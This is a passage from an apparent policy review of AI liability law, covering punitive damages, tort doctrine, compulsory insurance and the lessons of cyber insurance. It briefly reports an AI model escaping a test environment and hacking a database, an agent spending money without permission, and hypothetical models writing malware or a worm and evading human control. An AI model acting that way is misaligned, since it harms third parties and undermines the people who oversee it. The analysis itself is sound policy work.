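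Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, so his formula does not require them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, gives every sign the same weight and depends on yes-or-no answers to questions of degree. For example, if a system improved itself only slightly, a jury's decision about whether that counted could triple the award. Weil's formula is based on the right quantity, the uninsurable risk, but requires numbers that nobody yet knows how to measure well. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested as a compromise that researchers develop a simple checklist that approximates Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea and said a legislature could enact such a checklist, but he did not think the technical knowledge existed yet.

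### Hidden warnings and missing ones

A company might respond to Weil's rule by removing the near misses instead of the danger. Weil acknowledges this as a Goodhart problem, in which people improve a measurement without improving what it is supposed to measure. He describes a developer whose tests show that a new model may be misaligned. The developer could train away the behavior the tests found, which would be cheap but would probably leave the underlying problem in place. It could instead retrain the model from an earlier version or wait for better safety tools.

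In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replies that the formula must therefore put heavy weight on elasticity. This would help when a company's system had caused several kinds of harm. But Weil admits in his post on the formula that a company that eliminated every compensable harm would pay no punitive damages, whatever risk remained.

Some catastrophes may also come without a near miss. Filan worried that a very capable AI system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil thinks that many systems would fall in between. One might try to escape human control and fail, and another might care so much about a narrow goal that it did not mind being caught. He adds that the policy can work without companies paying damages, because those that expect a near miss to be costly may take enough care to prevent one. But he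 accepts that his framework would not deter a company with good reason to expect no near misses, and that such cases would require other policies.

### Insurance that grows with the danger

Weil proposes compulsory insurance partly because some developers do not believe in the risk. His example is Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed the idea that AI threatened human existence. Such a company might ignore punitive damages because it expected never to pay them. Under Weil's proposal, it would first have to persuade an insurer, whose business depends on not underestimating risks, to cover it, or convince investors to provide enough capital for the company to cover the risk itself.

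A regulator would test a model for dangerous capabilities and estimate the worst harm it could do. That estimate would determine the amount of coverage. The insurer would then run its own tests, including tests of whether the model was likely to misbehave, and set the price. A developer with a powerful but well-controlled model would need a large policy but might get it cheaply. To set coverage before training, the regulator would have to predict the model's capabilities.

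Weil prefers compulsory insurance to a license that a regulator either grants or refuses. A developer could deploy a risky system if the expected benefits were large enough to pay for the insurance, and the premium would give it a reason to reduce the risk before any accident. Insurance would also help determine where punitive damages begin. If a company showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would cover harms up to that amount, and only larger harms would count toward N.

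Whether insurers can reduce AI risk is a separate, disputed question. Trout argues that no company can insure against extinction, but that preventing insurable catastrophes should also reduce extinction risk to the extent that the two share causes. However, insurance does not solve the problem of missing warnings, because an insurer that also expects no near misses has no reason to charge for the punitive damages that would follow one.

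### Legal limits on punitive damages

American courts generally award punitive damages only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, a higher bar than negligence. Weil would remove this requirement because compensatory damages can be too low to deter harm even when nobody acted maliciously. But many judges and scholars see punitive damages as expressing society's disapproval, and on that view it seems wrong to punish a company that took reasonable care. Weil also admits that courts could not easily make an exception for AI alone, so the change would affect the rest of tort law. He expects the side effects to be small, since regulation already displaces lawsuits in many other fields with catastrophic risks.

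Some AI companies may face punitive damages even under the existing rule. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would invite them if it released a dangerous model and then told the court that it had been unable to reduce the danger, because it would have consciously disregarded a known risk. Some plaintiffs would therefore meet the recklessness requirement, but the size of the award would remain a problem.

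In the clinical-trial example, punitive damages are 200 times compensatory damages. If the near miss had a 10% chance and CT meant expected harm, they would be 2,000 times compensatory damages. The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's due process clause limits this ratio, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. A ratio of nine to one would allow the trial participants $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion that Weil wants the company to pay.

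Weil notes that some precedents allow much higher ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensatory award, and several justices considered the harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, while Weil's rule would also cover careful companies. Weil believes that a statute would help, because one purpose of the due process limits is to give defendants fair warning of the penalties they face. A court might still reject an award of this size, and the proposal would then lose most of its effect.

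### Asking a jury for a very small number

Weil expects each side to bring experts who disagree about the risk, as they do in other technical cases. He argues that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as their errors do not lean in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. He also points out that regulators would need to estimate the same risks with less information, because they would have to act before anything had gone wrong.

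Errors about tiny probabilities may not cancel out, however. Suppose the true chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.2%. Half of juries put it ten times too low, at 0.02%, and half put it ten times too high, at 2%. The awards would be $200 million and $20 billion, which average $10.1 billion, about five times the correct $2 billion. If the company could not pay the larger award in full, the average would be lower, but it would be right only by accident.

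Including extinction makes the calculation even more sensitive to the probability assumed. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them would add $80 billion to N, and a one-in-ten-million chance would add $8 billion. Few people could say with confidence which probability was right for a particular model.

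Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes this part of a wider criticism. He expects courts' estimates to be improvised, to vary widely and to miss much of the available information. He also thinks small harms with a clear connection to uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that punitive damages would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix. A company might decide good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. He shares the concern that the change would be unprecedented and might violate due process.

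Trout proposes that the government charge developers for the risk in advance. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they were in a regular survey. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays respondents more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as most other respondents are honest. Because developers would have an incentive to understate the risk, the agency could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

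In the clinical-trial example, the company could owe $2 billion under Trout's fee whether or not a near miss happened, so the fee would avoid the problems of unlikely, hidden and missing warnings. But it would depend on experts' guesses about disasters that have never occurred, and Trout says the survey method needs more testing. Weil objects to taxing AI risk in general because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a system is before its release. That objection also applies to parts of his own plan, because the regulator would need such an estimate to set the insurance requirement, and N is the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident.

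### Who could make the changes

Weil's paper also recommends some smaller legal changes, including one to wrongful-death damages. In almost every state, these damages leave out the value of the victim's life to the victim. Taken literally, this rule means that a quick and painless human extinction would produce no damages, since there would be no medical bills, suffering or surviving relatives. Weil doubts that courts would apply the rule this way when calculating N, but he wants legislatures to correct it.

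Weil also wants courts to define foreseeable harm broadly. A defendant usually pays only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen, and developers can foresee that a misaligned AI system might hurt someone, but rarely exactly how. He would have legislatures direct part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

| Change | Who could make it | Weil's view |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for advanced AI | State courts or legislatures | A fairly modest step, but not what courts will do by default |
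| A broad view of foreseeable harm | State courts, case by case | Not a huge step, but results may be inconsistent |
| Punitive damages without malice or recklessness | State courts or legislatures, within constitutional limits | Too large a change for courts to be likely to make |
| Damages for the value of the victim's own life | State legislatures | Not a huge step |
| Compulsory insurance | State legislatures or Congress | Not a large step for a legislature |

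Weil sees another advantage in legislation, which could establish in advance what companies would owe. Courts can announce a rule only when a case reaches them, and if AI advances very quickly, a catastrophe could come before the first important ruling. But Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue and that most statutory changes to tort law limit liability. He hopes that AI will be different because some of the alternatives, such as a ban on training more powerful models, are more drastic than making companies pay for the risks they take.

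## RAND's primer: what US tort law already does when AI causes mass harm

Weil wants to change tort law because he thinks it would let many AI developers avoid paying for catastrophic harm. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) are more optimistic that existing law would hold developers liable. Their 65-page primer, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, examines what a developer would owe today if its model caused large-scale harm or helped someone else cause it. It explains the main rules of tort law for readers without legal training and applies them to AI development. RAND published the primer through its Technology and Security Policy Center, which Open Philanthropy has funded.

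RAND's primer concludes that developers already face considerable liability, especially if they release models without rigorous safety procedures, and that they can reduce it by taking care. It also finds a lot of uncertainty. Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to AI, and as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, software makers have mostly avoided tort liability until now.

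### A cyberattack that kills 300 people

Suppose a criminal with little technical skill gets a frontier model to write malware, then uses the malware to shut down hospital computers in several states, and 300 patients die. The developer offered the model through its website and did not monitor accounts for signs of hacking, although most of its rivals did. The criminal has no money, so the families sue the developer for negligence.

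They first have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, and this protects the patients even though they never used the model. But judges can make exceptions on policy grounds. For example, courts have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid driver's licenses. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many AI misuse claims early for similar reasons, so that developers do not withhold widely useful abilities. Courts have been stricter about more dangerous things. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court recognized that whoever possesses anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The families would argue that the model is more like anthrax than a car, and the developer would dispute this.

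The families must also show breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Learned Hand's formula gives a rough answer by comparing a precaution's cost with the expected loss it would prevent. At $10 million per life, 300 deaths represent a loss of $3 billion. If monitoring would have lowered the chance of such an attack by half a percentage point, it was worth $15 million, and omitting it was negligent if it cost less than that. A jury would probably pay more attention to what other companies did. According to the RAND primer, courts usually treat a precaution that most of an industry takes as strong evidence of what reasonable care requires. The families therefore have a good case on breach.

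Causation in fact is harder to prove. The families must show that the criminal could not have carried out the attack without the model, and that monitoring would probably have stopped him. The developer might reply that the criminal would have opened a new account or used a rival's model. Weil argues that because AI models are opaque, it will often be hard to connect a developer's carelessness to an injury.

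Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when the defendant was clearly negligent. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had not been seen for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still made the defendant pay full damages. Judges may be less willing to relax the burden if it is unclear whether the developer was negligent.

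### The criminal in the middle

The families must also show proximate cause, which limits liability to harm with a close enough connection to the defendant's negligence. The developer would argue that the criminal's choice to attack hospitals broke that connection. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under the modern approach, a third party's misuse protects the defendant only if it was unforeseeable.

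AI companies have made this defense harder by publicly warning about misuse and building safeguards against it. The RAND primer notes in the developer's favor that many of these risks were new and had never led to actual harm. That point is weaker in 2026. Ramakrishnan cites a February 2026 report that a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. In June, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

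The families could lose even if the misuse was foreseeable, because judges apply foreseeability flexibly. Some courts require that the misuse was especially easy to foresee, and others have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the Oklahoma City bombing, is also discouraging for the families. A federal appeals court dismissed a product liability claim against the fertilizer's manufacturer because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. That test is based on what buyers expect and does little to address the safety of bystanders. But Ramakrishnan warns that similar reasoning can influence negligence cases, as it has in lawsuits over guns.

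### Who could recover, and how much

If the families won, they could recover damages for the deaths, and a hospital could recover for damaged equipment. A nearby business that lost customers because of the attack probably could not recover its losses, because negligence law generally covers purely economic loss, meaning lost money without an injury to the plaintiff's person or property, only in narrow circumstances. If the attack cost such businesses $2 billion, the developer would have no reason to count most of that when deciding how much to spend on safety.

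Judges also sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, so even an uncertain claim could cost the developer a lot of money. But a settlement would leave the legal questions unresolved for the next case.

### Open weights, industry custom and another state

Suppose the developer had instead released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone could then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it. The developer could not monitor its use or withdraw it.

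Releasing the weights openly would make breach easier to prove in some cases and harder in others. The families could argue that the developer should have kept the weights private, or at first shared them only with trusted users. But a jury would also have to consider the benefits of open release, including independent safety research and more competition among AI companies. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should fall on specific applications of a technology, not on the underlying model. Ramakrishnan rejects the idea that developers should never be liable for misuse.

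Causation would be harder to prove if the criminal had used downloaded weights. A developer can keep records of what people do with a model on its own service, but without such records the families might be unable to prove which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to release the weights, which is the riskier choice. He thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can hold that choice against the developer.

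In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills, so California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from manufacturers according to market share. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) lists market-share liability among the existing doctrines that might apply to AI. It would fit the malware case poorly, because DES pills were interchangeable, while AI models may differ in whether they can write the malware.

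If someone had stolen the weights from the developer's computers, the families could still sue for negligence and cite the anthrax case. Product liability would not help them, because it covers only products that a company has sold or distributed.

If the model had been available only through the developer's website and the company had followed industry custom, including monitoring, the families' case would be much weaker. They could still argue that the whole industry was too careless, or that the model was too dangerous to release even with the usual safeguards. Complying with safety regulations would not fully protect the developer either, unless a legislature had said so.

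The result could also depend on which state's tort law applies, which a court decides partly by where the harm occurred. One judge might follow the Florida anthrax case, while another might prefer *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which North Carolina's Supreme Court said that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make someone automatically liable when a third party uses it in a crime. Because the victims lived in several states, the developer might win in one court and lose in another on the same facts.

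### Safety documents as evidence

Juries have no official manual for the safe release of a frontier model, so their judgments depend heavily on documents that AI companies write themselves. The RAND primer recommends that safety-conscious developers publish their procedures and promote them through industry bodies. Courts may then treat those procedures as industry custom and judge less careful companies by them. For example, Anthropic gave a powerful new model to operators of critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely in 2026. If other companies adopt this practice, a developer that released a similar model to everyone at once would have to explain why.

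A company's safety framework could also be evidence against it. If the developer in the hospital case had promised to monitor accounts but failed to, the families could argue that it knew what reasonable care required. Laws in California and New York now require frontier developers to disclose safety protocols, so more plaintiffs will have such a document to cite, though companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague. The document may be less useful for showing what happened inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque, and plaintiffs may have to obtain internal records through the lawsuit.

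Test results can help either side. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI has cited its published safety scorecard as proof of thorough testing, while the family alleges that the company squeezed months of planned evaluation into one week. If tests had shown that the model in the hospital case could write dangerous malware, they would prove both that the developer had looked for the risk and that it knew about the risk before release. That knowledge could lead to punitive damages.

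A self-interested company may therefore decide it is safer not to investigate. Ramakrishnan sees this as a serious defect of tort law and wants regulators or independent experts to make sure companies test their models. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers as near-term steps that could help.

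### Would the law reach a careful developer?

Weil is more pessimistic about current law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says he is highly confident that it requires provable negligence, and that other legal scholars dispute his account only on minor points. On his reading, a developer that used accepted methods would seldom be liable, even if its model caused a disaster.

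The RAND primer mostly supports this reading. It warns developers that skip common precautions and tells careful developers that their care will reduce their liability. Weil differs mainly in emphasis, as he is more concerned with the danger that remains. Mackenzie Arnold raised a related problem in a statement for the US Senate, warning that courts may treat harm from a model's unexpected capabilities as unforeseeable and refuse to impose liability.

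Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing a model can itself be negligent challenges Weil more directly. He adds that social norms allow people to drive for pleasure despite the risk to others, but do not allow companies to release AI systems that might behave dangerously. Jurors might well agree if a model stole money or encouraged a child to commit suicide. They would find the hospital case harder if the developer had used every leading safeguard, and Weil is probably right that most such claims would fail.

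As Shavell showed, negligence can do more than strict liability to motivate a company that could not pay for all the harm. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and has a choice of safety programs:

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Company's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
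| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society. Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic program, because its combined cost to the company is the lowest, at $60 million. Under negligence, the company would choose the advanced program if it expected courts to accept that as reasonable care, because it would then spend $50 million and owe nothing.

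Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive program, but his numbers don't support this. The program costs $200 million, twice the company's expected loss from doing nothing. Even if courts required it, the company would do better financially to choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy. Negligence law can therefore improve on strict liability here and still leave most of the worthwhile risk reduction undone.

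### When an AI agent causes the harm

When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, causes harm without a criminal's help, the victim would not have to overcome the argument that a criminal broke the chain of causation. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model that wrote a computer worm during testing. The worm then escaped and damaged machines around the world. Something similar happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database.

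Another gap is that negligence law might provide no remedy when an AI causes only financial loss. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on eggs without its user's permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) warns that the same failure might have allowed much larger purchases. The user's loss would still have been purely financial.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law for such cases. Courts would require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person committed them, even when the victim loses only money. And a plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The second change might not help the hospital families, because a model that follows a criminal's instructions has not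 obviously malfunctioned. If the developer specifically intended the model to refuse, the families could argue that it had malfunctioned, since Ramakrishnan suggests the developer's intentions as one possible test.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also favors adjusting tort law over replacing it, but would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which falls under a stricter rule than negligence. Ramakrishnan doubts that the category fits, because a model's bad behavior is usually present in every copy.

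Legislators and courts have started to answer some of these questions. A 2025 California law prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. That year, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a chatbot user's suicide to go ahead, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The project aims to draw principles from existing tort law to guide courts, and Ramakrishnan is a participant.

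## Compulsory insurance: the nuclear model and the lessons of cyber insurance

Compulsory insurance is one of Weil's three instruments, but the most detailed plan for it comes from Cristian Trout, an AI policy researcher who models it on the American nuclear power industry. Unlike Weil, Trout would limit how much a developer could owe.

### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences," meaning events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, how the system failed, the type of weapon involved or the damage to critical infrastructure.

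After such an event, the developer of the model would be strictly liable. It would lose most of its usual defenses, though it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not, for instance, the business that had deployed the model. Trout expects this to reduce litigation and to help insurers, who would otherwise risk several policies paying out for the same disaster. The law would also cap total liability.

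Each frontier developer would have to buy insurance for this liability, because developers may be judgment-proof and because, as Weil agrees, some will underestimate the danger. Trout expects the most successful company to be one of them, a form of the "winner's curse." Compulsion also avoids the problem that the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy voluntary insurance. The cover would cost money, and Mark Geistfeld worries that some of it would duplicate insurance that victims already have.

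### The nuclear regime, layer by layer

In the early years of nuclear power, American electricity companies largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which guarantees a pool of money for members of the public harmed by an accident and limits what the industry owes. The Act now runs until the end of 2065. The current figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025).

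| Layer | Who pays | Maximum | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site | Pays victims quickly and gives insurers a reason to inspect plants |
| Premiums due only after an accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all | Raises far more than one owner or insurer could |
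| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all | Covers some claims beyond the first two layers |
| Further relief | Congress decides | No set amount | Leaves open who bears the rest |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the first two layers at $15.5 billion combined, and the surcharge brings the total to a little over $16 billion. At $10 million per life, that would cover compensation for about 1,600 deaths.

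If an accident caused $5 billion of harm, the insurance pool would pay the first $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors would split the other $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. The owners pay nothing into this second layer until an accident happens, so the system is cheap in ordinary years. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

The best-known test of the system was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and the insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was about half of the $140 million then available in the first layer, so the other reactor owners never had to contribute.

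Price-Anderson does more to compensate victims than to make operators careful. If a company with one reactor causes an accident that does $15.5 billion of harm to its neighbors, its own assessment is $158 million, about 1% of the harm. Its insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of the other 94 reactors pay nearly $15 billion. The company may also lose its plant.

The regime therefore depends on insurers and an industry body to monitor the operator. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and can add a surcharge to the premium of a site with weaker safety engineering. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the electricity companies own, covers damage to the plants and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. Trout cites a case in which the institute shared its unheeded warnings with a utility's board and federal regulators,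 which led to the firing of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

Trout credits insurers with a large part in the nuclear industry's improved safety record. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the insurers produced.

### Who pays above the cap

A cap leaves losses above it with victims and taxpayers. Trout sees little benefit in a cap much above $200 billion, which would cover 20,000 deaths at $10 million per life. Under that cap, if a disaster killed a million people, victims and taxpayers would bear 98% of the harm.

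Weil's argument in Noema about harm that exceeds a company's ability to pay counts against any such limit, because a legal cap weakens incentives just as bankruptcy does. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, also support strict liability and compulsory insurance for some AI harms. But they want punitive damages to cover the uninsurable risk, while Trout's cap would exempt developers from liability for it.

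Trout defends the cap mainly by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. A law that set the cap well above what a developer could pay, and required insurance, would make the developer responsible for more than it is today. Without a cap, he expects premiums to be prohibitive. He also doubts that liability above $200 billion would make developers much more careful. They would probably build or release less instead, which he considers a drawback because of AI's wider benefits.

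The bankruptcy argument works better for startups than for the largest companies. In his 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, and their market values in the trillions. A $200 billion cap could reduce how much these companies stand to lose. He also argues in that article that competition is plausibly driving companies to release AI too fast and too widely, which weakens his point about building less. If he is right, some reduction in activity would be a benefit, and reducing activity is the main effect that strict liability adds to negligence.

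Insurance could also cover only a small part of a $200 billion liability. Trout estimates that even companies with several of the largest policies have less than $20 billion of cover in total. The developer would have to pay the rest from its own assets.

### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government insure against disasters that private insurers cannot cover. He argues that it already bears this risk, because it cannot credibly promise to withhold aid from disaster victims or to let a vital industry collapse. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would charge developers for that protection in advance, through the fee on each training run that he offers as an alternative to Weil's punitive damages.

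Whether the fee made AI safer would depend on how it was set. Trout points out that the government used to charge nuclear operators an indemnity fee equal to a plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier. Once an operator had chosen the size of its plant, no safety measure could lower the fee. He wants fees that reflect risk, which he would estimate by regularly surveying experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum.

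If the experts predict, on average, that 10% of the group will choose the highest risk category and 25% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. Developers could keep fees down by all understating the risk. But each developer's answers would affect only its rivals' fees, so it could gain an advantage by answering honestly and raising those fees. Developers could also share how dangerous they thought the technology was without revealing technical secrets.

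The plan may partly share the weakness of the nuclear fee. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. His sample survey question is how likely a certain disaster is for an AI trained with a certain amount of computing power. A careful developer and a careless one might then pay the same amount for models of the same size, unless the survey also covered individual companies.

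Trout would spend the revenue partly on safety research, using a matching system called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The system favors research that several companies need but none wants to pay for alone.

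For human extinction, the program would work as a tax and not as insurance, since no government would survive to pay claims.

### Making rivals share the bill

The second layer of Price-Anderson makes each reactor owner liable for accidents at other companies' plants. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, similarly proposes that if one frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. His immediate model is the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Friedman was a law student at the University of Pennsylvania and a 2025 summer fellow at LawAI, whose fellowship program Open Philanthropy had supported in 2023.

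Each company's share would depend on its risk, measured by a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose a disaster causes $300 billion of harm and the responsible company can pay $50 billion. Four rivals must cover the other $250 billion. If the formula assigns them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they owe $100 billion, $75 billion, $50 billion and $25 billion.

Friedman hopes the prospect of such a bill would change how the companies treat one another. A developer that slows down to work on safety may now lose ground to a rival, and if it invents a good safety tool, the rival can copy it. Under shared liability, a reckless rival would be a financial danger, so companies would have a reason to monitor each other, agree on safety practices and give useful tools away. He suggests an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate in these ways legally.

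Developers might take more risks if their rivals had to help pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own money first. He is not sure this is always wise, because the bankrupt company might be close to an important safety advance, or a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its technology. Having rivals contribute before that point could work if the company had to repay them over time.

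The example also shows two problems. The smallest company's $25 billion share might bankrupt it as well, whereas Price-Anderson limits each reactor's contribution to a sum that its owner can probably afford. And a formula based on computing power, model size and revenue measures a company's size more than its carefulness. Friedman acknowledges that his plan depends on liability law. If courts rarely held the first company liable, its rivals would face little risk of having to pay.

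### Why cyber insurance did little for security

All these plans need someone to tell which developers are dangerous. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can do this, based on the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures. LawAI published their summary of the research.

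The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, and the market took about 20 years to mature, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers had very little information at the start because companies did not have to report most attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. State laws did require companies to disclose breaches of personal data, so early policies mostly covered those.

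Even after insurers had built up their own records, those records predicted future losses poorly because attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers failed to anticipate a surge in 2019 and 2020 in ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar trouble with AI because many AI incidents will stay secret, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model.

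Insurers also struggled to judge how well a customer protected itself. They relied on long questionnaires that often missed important details of how a company had set up its defenses. More thorough inspections might have driven customers to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security often saved nothing on insurance.

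Insurers also lacked good evidence about which defenses worked, partly because the lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes kept the findings out of the records, in case a plaintiff obtained them. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped customers limit their liability without making attacks much less likely. They fear that AI insurers would likewise pay for lawyers and symbolic safeguards. CSIS adds, from their fuller study, that insurers arguably helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

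The last difficulty is that one failure can hurt many customers at once. Thousands of companies depend on the same few cloud services and operating systems, so an insurer cannot spread its risk by signing up more of them. Cyber insurers responded by limiting how much risk they took on. A few AI models now underlie many products, so insurers have the same reason to limit the AI risk they take on.

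Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity when logging in, standard practice. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that many insurers require it, but say questionnaires often fail to show whether a company has set it up properly. They also think insurers could handle some AI risks well, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to be counted. For most other AI risks, they would start with compulsory reporting of the kind California's SB 53 introduced.

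### When insurance could make AI safer

Trout answered the skeptics in his December 2025 article and in a shorter piece the next month, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026). He is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance, so his employer would benefit if more companies bought it. He says he finished the research before he joined and AIUC did not pay for it. His funders were the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and GovAI, which Open Philanthropy has also supported. AIUC is linked to this network through its co-founder Rune Kvist, who sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to a biography in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

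Trout accepts that insurance can make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He thinks this is most likely where companies already have poor incentives to be careful. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbors but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits when any of the houses is safer, so it has more reason to pay for fire prevention. Similarly, one AI company's safety research helps its rivals, and one company's disaster would damage all their reputations.

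The insurer must also be able to act on its incentives. Trout finds that conditions are best when a single specialized insurer covers a few large customers against catastrophes, because it can inspect each customer closely and no competitor can use its research. The insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could save money by keeping standards low. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm however low the industry's standards were, so its best way to save money would be to prevent accidents.

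Insurance also works only if there is liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on frontier AI, whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

Trout disputes some of the lessons from cyber insurance. Insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they could test AI models directly. Even crude premiums based on a company's size would make it more expensive to deploy AI widely. He also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable in most years, which suggests that insurers priced the overall risk reasonably well. But profits are weak evidence of safety because, as he acknowledges, insurers protected themselves partly by refusing to cover the worst cases.

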